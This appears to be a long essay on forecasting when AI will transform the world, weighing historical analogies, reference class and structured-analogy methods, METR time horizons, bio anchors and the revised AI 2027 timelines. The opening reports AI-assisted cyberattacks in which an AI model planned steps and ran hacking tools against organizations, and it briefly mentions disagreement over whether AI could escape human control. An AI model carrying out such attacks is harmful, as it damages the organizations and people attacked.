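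The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. In these attacks, an AI model planned the steps, ran ordinary hacking tools, read the results and tried again. It exploited old weaknesses that a competent human could also have exploited, but attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

Something harmful that copies itself easily and spreads between connected systems resembles a virus. Savage Minds describes an attack on a single software supplier, Optimizely, that exposed visitors to the websites of 178 organizations, including the BBC and HSBC. It also quotes Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, who said Britain was heading for something "potentially as dramatic as Covid." Savage Minds questions such warnings, partly because the firms that issue them often sell protection, and it acknowledges that the "digital pandemic" has so far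 been a series of local events.

The official forecast is more modest than Lawrence's. The NCSC thinks it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware against British power stations, airports or hospitals by 2028. One such attack could be serious without shutting down the country. Defenders can send out a software fix much faster than anyone could make and distribute a vaccine. The NCSC issued 110,000 notifications and warnings about a single family of vulnerabilities.

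But organizations have to install the fix, and Horne complained that far too many keep outdated systems running for one more year to save money. Institutional inertia delays the change when a firm is deciding whether to give office work to AI, but it makes the damage worse when an attacker already has the tools. Weeks's 18 to 36 months is therefore a reasonable objection to a forecast of sudden unemployment, but not to a forecast of a sudden attack.

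The British government also responded faster to this sudden harm than to the general advance of AI. Its response to the harm was something like a pandemic response. Within three days of the department's announcement, Burnham had ordered an investigation, an outside review and a rapid assessment of defenses across government. The wider international agreement he wants on AI has to wait for Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

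### Why it gives no date and no probability

Ezra Klein made the comparison before Shumer did, in a New York Times column from March 12, 2023, reprinted in Friendly Letter's *Ezra Klein on AI*. He recalled the early days of COVID, when normal life went on although lockdowns were clearly coming. *The Difficulty of Living in Exponential Time* quotes him arguing that governments should no longer deliberate at their usual pace.

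Klein may have been right about governments. But almost three years passed between his column and Shumer's essay, about fifty times as long as the three weeks of early 2020. If thoughtful people could feel in 2023 that it was like February 2020, and feel the same in 2026, people can't use that feeling to tell how close the AI transformation is.

The comparison with February 2020 can't show how likely it is that AI transformation is near, because people chose that example knowing the alarm had been right. Whether half of all such alarms prove correct or only one in a hundred, someone looking for a past example that resembles AI will think of one that did, because those are the ones people remember. Hearing the comparison is therefore about equally likely at either rate, so it isn't evidence for one over the other (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

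People compare AI to COVID in February 2020, not to Ebola in 2014, when the official projection proved far too high. But someone who believed the Ebola projection had much the same experience as someone who worried about COVID that February. Both heard frightening numbers from experts, and both had friends who thought they were overreacting. Weeks complains that the COVID comparison makes skepticism feel like dangerous denial. People dismiss false alarms as well as true ones, so their dismissal of warnings about AI is hardly a reason to believe those warnings.

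om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* offers a version that claims much less. During the pandemic, people watched scientists argue, reverse themselves and sometimes turn out wrong in public, and the same is happening with AI, where the results aren't in.

COVID-19 proved that daily life in rich countries can change within weeks, and that reasonable people can dismiss a warning shortly before it comes true. A sudden change from AI should therefore not be treated as impossible. Estimating how likely it is requires a larger set of cases, chosen without regard to how they turned out.

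## Choosing among historical comparisons

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a team of academics and teachers who were writing a curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each of them wrote down how long the project would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same point. He said that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought their team was slightly below average. They carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

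Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, points out that the expert made two forecasts of the same project. On his own slip of paper, he had forecast 30 months or less, although he already knew about the other teams. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo had argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that this is typical, because people treat their current problem as unique and neglect statistics on past cases.

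Kahneman wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the close match between the expert's answer and the eight years the project took was surely a fluke. Well-chosen past cases show only roughly where the answer lies, but that may be enough to show that everyone's guess is far off.

### Reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, turned the idea into a three-step procedure. The forecaster finds a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable. She records how those projects turned out. Then she works out where the new project probably falls among them.

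Rail projects, for example, cost on average 44.7 percent more than their planners had forecast. A planner who expects a new line to cost $1 billion would start from about $1.45 billion and widen her range to match the spread of past overruns. She can do this without knowing what will go wrong. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues had reviewed several hundred transport forecasts, and none used this method. The British government adopted it for large transport projects in 2004.

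Reference class forecasting works well for railways because planners have many finished projects to study and mostly err in the same direction, either because they are too optimistic or because they understate costs to win funding. Forecasts about AI can err in either direction, so a forecaster can't simply add a standard correction. Flyvbjerg also concedes two limitations that apply to transformative AI: the method may miss outcomes more extreme than anything in the past, and a good reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies.

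People who estimate the cost of fusion power plants face a similar problem, since nobody has built a fleet of them. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), Britain's fusion program and others like it borrow cases from nuclear fission, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport. It is unclear whether a space telescope's overruns are a good guide to a reactor's, but planners have no better source of data. They can at least measure every project in money, whereas someone comparing AI with electricity and with the printing press has no common unit.

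### Structured analogies

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) describes a method for forecasting from a handful of loosely similar cases instead of hundreds of close ones. Green and Armstrong suspected that people who reason from history usually find one case that supports their forecast and stop looking. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Eastport, Maine, its officials relied only on the example of Milford Haven, a port in Wales that hadn't operated for long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

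Their procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, neutral description of the situation and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar situations.
3. Each expert lists as many similar cases as possible, without yet asking how similar they are.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10, and matches its outcome to one on the list.
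5. The administrator derives the forecast by a rule chosen in advance, such as taking the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

The order matters because an expert who looks at outcomes first can keep the cases that suit her. The administrator applies the rule, so the expert also can't drop her cases if she dislikes the result.

Green and Armstrong tested the method on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts and threw out answers from experts who recognized them.

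| How the experts forecast | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing at random | 28% |
| Unaided judgment | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one case only | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The 60 percent comes from only 23 forecasts. People who can think of several cases may also be more careful forecasters with any method, and the researchers did not assign experts to methods at random. Much of the overall gain comes from the dam dispute, where accuracy rose from 50 to 92 percent. Without it, the gap between the two methods shrinks from 14 percentage points to about 10. On the takeover, only 8 percent of the structured forecasts were right, while guessing would give 25 percent, so experience can mislead a whole group.

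The rule also did better than the experts who supplied the cases. In 22 instances, experts' predictions contradicted their own analogies. Those predictions were right 25 percent of the time, while the rule applied to the same analogies would have been right 45 percent of the time. Experts with five or more years of experience in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

In a later test, *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015) found a smaller benefit. Structured analogies improved accuracy by an average of 8.4 percent over unaided judgment. Group discussion improved it by 54.4 percent, although collaboration hadn't helped in the earlier study. Using structured analogies is therefore probably better than picking a single case, but nobody should expect 60 percent from it on AI. Nobody has lived through an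 AI transformation, whereas the forecasters who reached that figure had lived through something similar to the event they were predicting.

### Four sets of cases for AI

The event to forecast is the arrival of transformative AI. The next step is to group past cases by what they had in common at the start, and only then look at how they ended. Using February 2020 alone as a comparison selects a case by its outcome, but COVID-19 can be included as one of the outbreaks that alarmed experts, along with Ebola in 2014. "Failed predictions of upheaval" also selects cases by outcome, so the proper set is all predictions of upheaval, including any that came true.

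Steam engines, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most industries found uses for them. The economist Paul David studied how American factories adopted the electric motor. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove factory machines. Their share was a little over half in the early 1920s, when manufacturing productivity finally surged.

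Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large motor that turned the same shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. But this required new buildings, and owners were slow to abandon old ones that still worked.

About 40 years passed between the first power stations and electricity's main effect on productivity. If ChatGPT's release in 2022 corresponds to the first power stations, the same delay would put AI's main effect around 2062. Counting instead from 2012, when neural networks began winning image recognition contests, would put it around 2052.

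Newer technologies have tended to spread faster. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and estimated in 2010 that countries had adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, with shorter delays for recent ones. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries' lag behind rich ones in adopting new technologies had shrunk, but the gap in how heavily people used them had widened. AI may also spread quickly without being used heavily, since many ChatGPT users use it only lightly.

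This set provides a good deal of evidence about delay but very little about whether AI will be that important. People call a technology general-purpose only after many industries have found uses for it, so the set contains only successes. To estimate the chance that AI will join them, a forecaster would also have to count the technologies that once looked just as promising but stayed small.

**Sudden jumps in technology.** AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured how many years ahead of its trend each advance came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been growing by 2 a year. If it is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, a jump of 95 years.

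AI Impacts (2019) started from about ninety suggestions of possible jumps and studied 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, and 15 had one of a century or more. Some of the early data were so patchy that a jump might only reflect missing records, but ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a century, in 12 of the 38 trends. AI Impacts treats these figures as an upper limit because its researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to jump. Even so, a trend had on average only about 0.001 clear century-size jumps a year, or roughly a 1 percent chance per decade.

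*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. In the roughly thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives became about four times as powerful for their weight. The first nuclear weapons, which relied on newly discovered physics, were over two thousand times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives.

The jump in speed that came with the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, had a different cause. Planes had been getting faster for years, but they couldn't set a record for crossing the ocean until they could fly about 1,600 miles. Once they could, years of gradual gains in speed showed up in the record at once. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles. AI could cross a threshold like this in a particular job if an employer can't use a system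 until it makes few enough mistakes.

A jump in what a technology could do often changed little about how people lived. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it apparently never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for a long document. In the AI Impacts data, 13 of 16 trends in a product's features, such as a ship's size, had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, compared with 2 of 6 trends closer to a product's purpose. Penicillin produced no such jump in US deaths from syphilis.

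Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them almost impossible when a trend is already fast. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress is about 17 doublings, so a ten-year jump would multiply it by roughly 145,000. If it doubles every four months, the same jump would multiply it by about a billion. A forecaster can therefore be fairly confident that no such jump is coming, but a trend that fast could transform a great deal of work without one.

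**Changes in the growth of the world economy.** The economist Robin Hanson divides history into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with much faster growth than the one before. By rough estimates, the world economy doubled about every 1,000 years in the farming era and has doubled about every 30 years since 1820. Another speedup of the same size would cut the doubling time to about eleven months.

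This set has only two speedups, and the predicted timing of the next one depends almost entirely on whether the forecaster counts years or doublings. Two speedups in about 10,000 years give a chance of about 0.2 percent per decade. But the farming era lasted about ten doublings, and the industrial era has already had about seven. If the industrial era also lasts ten, at its average pace so far, the next speedup would come around 2120. Both ways of counting are reasonable, and two cases are too few to tell which is right. The set also leaves out bursts of growth that faded, such as the one in China under the Song dynasty.

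People have often announced that the world was about to change completely. William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on October 22, 1844. Yascha Mounk recalls that at a 2017 meeting in Silicon Valley, someone pointed at a green field and said robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post from late 2025, asks how often beliefs in a coming new age have been correct and suggests "0.00%?"

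A long run of failed predictions does not justify giving the next one a zero chance of coming true. Under Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, a forecaster who has seen *s* successes in *n* cases gives the next case a (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) chance of success. After 100 failures and no successes, that is 1/102, or about 1 percent. Predictions of human extinction could not have had a recorded success anyway, since nobody would have survived to record it.

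Some predictions of smaller upheavals have come true. In the 1990s many people said that the internet would upend newspapers and shops, and it did. Nobody seems to have compiled a fair list of such predictions, so their true success rate is unknown. How people arrived at a prediction also matters. A date derived from scripture has little in common with a forecast based on measured progress, except that both sound extreme. The New Atlantis' *Why This AI Moment May Be the Real Deal* grants that earlier excitement about AI justified skepticism, but argues that the newer systems are different because they can do many unrelated tasks. In the structured analogies method, that is a reason to rate the earlier disappointments as less similar to the present case.

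| Set of cases | Where AI fits least well | Timing | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General-purpose technologies | Motors and computers did no research of their own | 2050s or 2060s at electricity's pace, sooner if delays keep shrinking | Very large, but the set contains only successes |
| Sudden jumps in technology | AI's trend is already fast | About 1% per decade for a century-size jump in a given trend | Large on one measure, often small in daily life |
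| Changes in world growth | Only two past cases | Around 2120, or thousands of years away | Larger than the industrial revolution |
| Predictions of upheaval | Many had no measurements behind them | No date, and most predicted dates pass quietly | Usually little or nothing |

Under Green and Armstrong's rule, a forecaster who rates general-purpose technologies as most similar would predict a very large change several decades from now, while one who rates the predictions of upheaval as most similar would predict that nothing much will happen. None of the four sets makes a transformation within two or three years likely. This is evidence against Jurkovic's 2027 and the short end of Shumer's range, but it is weaker than four independent results would be, because all four sets come from a world in which people did all the inventing.

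### Is AI a normal technology?

The best-known case for comparing AI with electricity is *AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the word doesn't mean minor. They use it to reject treating AI as something like a separate species, whether people expect it to save humanity or destroy it.

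In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview with Mounk, Narayanan said AI might transform the world on the scale of electricity or the industrial revolutions. He expects this to take decades, because so many things have to go right before a better model leads to a useful change in the economy. Mounk replied that something as big as electricity still sounds fairly abnormal. Narayanan roughly agrees with people who expect transformative AI about its scale, but disagrees with them about timing and about whether AI could escape human control.

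In September 2025 the two scientists wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that readers who adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. The thesis is mainly about the delay between a capability and its effects, so the strength or weakness of a single model is little evidence for or against it. This makes the thesis harder to test. The most useful evidence would be how long particular industries take to change once a reliable product exists.

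*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by Narayanan on the World Bank's website, gives "individuals creating simple apps using AI" as an example of early adoption. Shumer's four-hour app fits that description, which places it well before the stage at which organizations adapt. Lee Vinsel told a conference of historians in November that people were taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). His remark describes how people use today's products, so it is weaker evidence about products that would do a whole job.

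Critics reply that there is no real precedent for AI that does research. Factory owners had to wait for engineers to work out how to use electric motors. If AI can do the engineers' work, it can shorten the delay that the electricity comparison predicts, and if it can also do AI research, it can speed up its own improvement. The 2026 essay *ai is not normal technology* adds that the normal-technology thesis is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Its author admits to wanting this too, but what people want has no bearing on whether the thesis is right.

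How much AI could shorten the delay depends on what causes it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories spent 15 of the 40 years working out how to use motors and 25 replacing buildings and retraining people. An AI that worked out how to use the motors ten times as fast would cut the 15 years to 1.5, and the total to 26.5. To bring the total under ten years, it would also have to speed up rebuilding and retraining, or help new firms displace old ones. Software firms have few buildings to replace, so their delay could shrink much more than that of hospitals.

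AI also has partial precedents in earlier technologies that were used to improve themselves. Machinists have long used machine tools to make better machine tools, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. Those technologies improved steadily without runaway growth, but people still made the main decisions at every step. How well the comparison fits AI depends on how much of that decision-making AI can take over.

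The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's agents completed twice the share of short research tasks on their own in October as in March, and METR measured a near doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay arguing from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Their *At a glance* lists it with a June essay that says AI hasn't replaced software engineers "and won't." The August essay can be right about that summer and out of date by the next summer. The June essay makes a much stronger claim, and the history of electric motors alone can't support it.

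Showing that AI belongs to no earlier class would remove a reason to expect slow change, but it wouldn't give a reason to expect fast change. A forecaster who sets history aside has to rely on the details of the case, such as how quickly agents are improving and which steps still need a person. Kahneman's team relied on the same kinds of details when it estimated 18 to 30 months for its project.

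### What people mean by "outside view"

Forecasters who prefer history to such details often say they are taking the outside view. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) that the term had come to cover far too much. He had helped compile the AI Impacts study, so he wasn't objecting to the use of history.

He thought the outside view works best when there are many past cases, so it seemed backwards to him when someone said that any attempt to understand AI takeoff must use it because nobody has seen one. The term originally meant reference class forecasting, but he found that people had also begun to use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods, adjusting by feel for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference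 class.

He mainly worries that the weaker methods benefit from the original one's good reputation. Studies of forecasting support looking up how similar projects turned out, but not saying "on the outside view, this is unlikely" when the speaker only means that it feels strange. He proposed that people drop the term "outside view" and name the method they are using. An analogy, for example, is like a reference class "but with lower standards," with fewer cases and looser similarities.

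Some readers disagreed in later reviews of the post. One found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful and thought misuse was a poor reason to abandon it. Another kept both terms for two broad styles of reasoning, looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms. This reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's model of growth an outside view made the argument sound stronger than it was.

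Kokotajlo's complaint applies to most of the table above. The 38 technological trends and the 15 technologies in Comin and Hobijn's data are reference classes, though neither closely matches AI. Electric motors are a single analogy, and the two changes in world growth are only two analogies. The predictions of upheaval could become a reference class if someone compiled a fair list, but for now people mostly cite the ones that failed. A historical argument that transformation will take decades can therefore rest on a statistic from many cases or on a story about factory owners, and a forecaster should give the story less weight.

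### Always betting that nothing will happen

A forecaster can also skip the choice of cases and always bet that the world will carry on as before. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander compares this to a guard in a shop that hardly anyone would want to rob. Whenever the guard hears a noise, he assumes it is the wind, and he is right 99.9 percent of the time. But the owner could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. Similarly, a futurist who dismisses every announcement of a new technology would have an excellent record but provide no more information than the rock.

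In another of his examples, a volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally worry. Others always say it won't erupt, and she promotes them because they are almost always right. After five hundred years, all her advisers are of the second kind, and then the volcano erupts.

The usual ways of scoring forecasts barely penalize this. Suppose there is one eruption in 1,000 years. An adviser who gives 0 percent every year gets an average Brier score of 0.001, where zero is perfect. A second adviser, who can read the lava a little, gives 20 percent in the year of the eruption and in four quiet years, and 0 percent in the rest. Her score is 0.0008. The difference is easy to miss, and four of her five warnings were false alarms, but only she gave the islanders a reason to leave in time. A logarithmic score, which depends on the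 probability a forecaster gave to what happened, would separate the two completely, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who put 0 percent on an event that occurred.

This limits what a forecaster's record can show. Someone who has been right about hundreds of ordinary questions may have done it by expecting no change, which is little evidence of how well they would predict a rare, large change. If ten such forecasters agree only because they all know the same base rate, their agreement adds nothing to the forecast of one.

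*Rock is Strong*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Alexander, partly defends the rock. In some areas, a simple rule is enough for someone who only wants an answer that is almost always right. A household can therefore ignore most announcements about new technology, but a government office that watches for upheaval can't, because it exists to detect the rare exceptions.

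## How forecasts of AI have fared

For most of AI's history, people who predicted that AI would not soon transform the world were right. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could, but by 1985 they could do very little of it. Writing some of the first AI programs had given Simon plenty of feedback on what programs could do at the time, but no way to check his forecasts of what they would do twenty years later.

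Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions like Simon's in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. The predictions that had already failed looked much like those whose dates had not yet passed.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were no different from other people's. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, and they agreed with her. The column recorded how each person had arrived at the prediction, but they had taken it to show who was an expert. When AI Impacts reclassified the forecasters, it found that those working directly on human-level AI had given earlier dates than other AI researchers. The study is still decent evidence that people tend to put AI about twenty years away, but it doesn't show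 that expertise is worthless. Published dates probably also lean early, because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write about it than someone who expects it in two hundred.

### Mathematics ahead of schedule

By 2022 careful forecasters were making the opposite mistake. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts answered questions about AI and other global risks. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that by 2025 an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary school students. The experts gave an 8.6 percent chance. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard.

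The forecasters were wrong about more than the Olympiad. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6 percent. The experts were clearly less wrong, though the four questions were not independent tests.

AI has since progressed even faster in mathematics. The best score on the research-level problems in Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Two months later, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

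Mathematics is a favorable case for AI, though, because computers can check many answers automatically, which lets developers train a model by trial and error. The same is true of much programming. A forecaster who moves every AI date earlier because of the Riemann hypothesis assumes equally fast progress in work where answers are harder to check.

### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon was meant to replace impressions of progress with a number. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to finish each one. It gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to the results:

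*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a task takes a human, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

GPT-5 is a useful example because METR published two points on its curve. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a collection of short posts on LessWrong, gives GPT-5's horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent success and 25 minutes at 80 percent. Those two points make *b* about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours. Success therefore declines gradually as tasks get longer, even past the 50 percent horizon. The horizon is measured in the time a person needs for a task, and Ballerano (2026) stresses in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*, an Italian column, that it is not how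 long the model itself works.

In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon at roughly 14 hours, six times GPT-5's six months earlier. At that rate the horizon would double about every ten weeks, much faster than the usual estimates of four to seven months. One commenter on *METR's 14h 50% Horizon Impacts the Economy More Than ASI* dismissed the figure as noise because the test had few tasks left that the model could fail. METR had warned of the same problem, and by September, as Ballerano explains, its tests were unreliable above 16 hours.

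On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, has estimated that the strongest models can finish tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This is an extrapolation from their scores on Anthropic's capability index, which he converted into task lengths.

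People who extended the trend in 2025 mostly guessed too low. After GPT-5 came out, Ryan Greenblatt extrapolated in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the length of tasks models can finish would double every 170 days. He concluded that models would need about four more years to finish month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability. GPT-5 could finish 25-minute tasks at that reliability, so his rate implied a little over an hour by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released that month, reached four hours. A reader of tdo's post had called GPT-5's 25 minutes strong evidence against the scenario *AI 2027*, which projected faster growth, to four hours by the end of 2025. No model reached four hours in 2025, as he expected, but Claude Mythos Preview did so only a few months after the scenario's date.

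Some of the early doublings in AI time horizons were easier than later ones. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If time horizons have kept doubling at the same pace over the harder range, models' underlying ability has probably been growing faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports this, finding acceleration on three of four measures, apparently driven by models trained to reason before they answer.

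The larger problem is that we can infer little about messy work from the horizon. In one task from METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested something closer to an ordinary job by giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index.

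In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Converting the models' capability scores into METR's units gives time horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

Part of this gap arises because METR times a generally skilled person who is new to the task, while a company's estimates assume someone who knows the field. Naam says that difference could account for as much as a factor of ten. That would leave a factor of three or four, or about two doublings, which is only eight months of progress at recent rates. More importantly, he finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. Five months at one company is a short series, but if the gap keeps widening,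 a forecaster can't convert one measure into the other by adding a fixed delay.

### The missing factor in "biological anchors"

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra finished a draft of the best-known calculated forecast of transformative AI. She used biological "anchors," such as the human brain, to estimate how much computing it would take to train such an AI. She then estimated when someone could afford that much computing as chips got cheaper, budgets grew, and better algorithms reduced the amount needed. Her median date was around 2050.

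Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a reading of an essay by Scott Alexander, credits Cotra's report with recognizing that making models larger would make them much more capable, predicting the AI boom, and introducing ideas such as time horizons. Alexander attributes the error in its forecast date to one badly estimated number, the rate of algorithmic progress. The only study of that rate at the time was by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. Its figure turned out to be far too low for language models, and Cotra had rounded it down further.

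Estimates differ on how fast the computing needed for a given result falls, and these differences compound quickly. Hernandez and Brown found that it halved every 16 months in image recognition. Cotra assumed a halving time of two to three years, while later work on language models found about eight months.

| Computing needed halves every | Reduction after ten years |
| --- | --- |
| 2.5 years | 16 times |
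| 16 months | 180 times |
| 8 months | 33,000 times |

So after a decade, an AI would need about 2,000 times less computing under the last assumption than under the first. Even if everything else in the model were right, the predicted date would still be decades too late.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure mattered more, and that Cotra would have adjusted some other number if a better rate had produced a date that sounded absurd in 2020. The commenter pointed out that when she later moved her forecast to an earlier date, she made about five changes to the model, none of them a simple increase in that rate. She had attributed the revision mostly to thinking and talking with people, and it went in the same direction as opinion around her.

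Alexander replied that she had little room to choose because she had only one study to draw on. He argued that even if she had rounded its figure up, the date would have been much too late. His explanation is better supported, since anyone can check the arithmetic, and the commenter admitted that the alternative is hard to falsify. Both explanations could be true, because a forecaster who gets a date of 2050 when her colleagues expect something similar has little reason to look for a missing factor of 2,000.

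### The moving dates of *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario, on April 3, 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says the dates roughly followed Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, but that median had moved to 2028 by the time they published. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it the single most likely year, and because changing it "would be annoying." Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed.

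The most likely year can come before the median because the distribution has a long tail. A forecaster might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, but spread most of the rest over the following decades, so she would still bet against 2027.

The authors have since revised their dates several times:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
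| Mid-2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. It has a Superhuman AI Researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The last row therefore gives an earlier date for a harder milestone.

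When the December model gave later dates, some news reports said the group had backed away from its prediction. Longterm Wiki's *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* summarizes the group's reply that it had never been confident in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's date more than a year earlier, and Lifland's by about as much, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). This returned Kokotajlo's forecast to his original year.

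For the August forecast in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) combined three methods, which extrapolated time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and "coding uplift" (how many times faster AI makes software engineers). Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and he and his coauthors concede in a footnote that they may have leaned toward their existing views without noticing.

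For the uplift method, Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and put the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But current uplift is badly measured. If it were only 1.04, which he treated as a lower bound, reaching 20 would take almost nine doublings, and the date would be two years later, in the spring of 2030.

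The AI Futures Project also graded its own scenario, estimating in August that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace. The scenario's largest miss was public attention to AI, which a survey showed was hardly growing. The authors still thought AI had become much more prominent. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) trusted the survey more, because the authors' impression came from the kind of people who react to AI news. Kokotajlo agreed that others should trust the survey over his impression. The scenario had also expected China to merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which had not happened.

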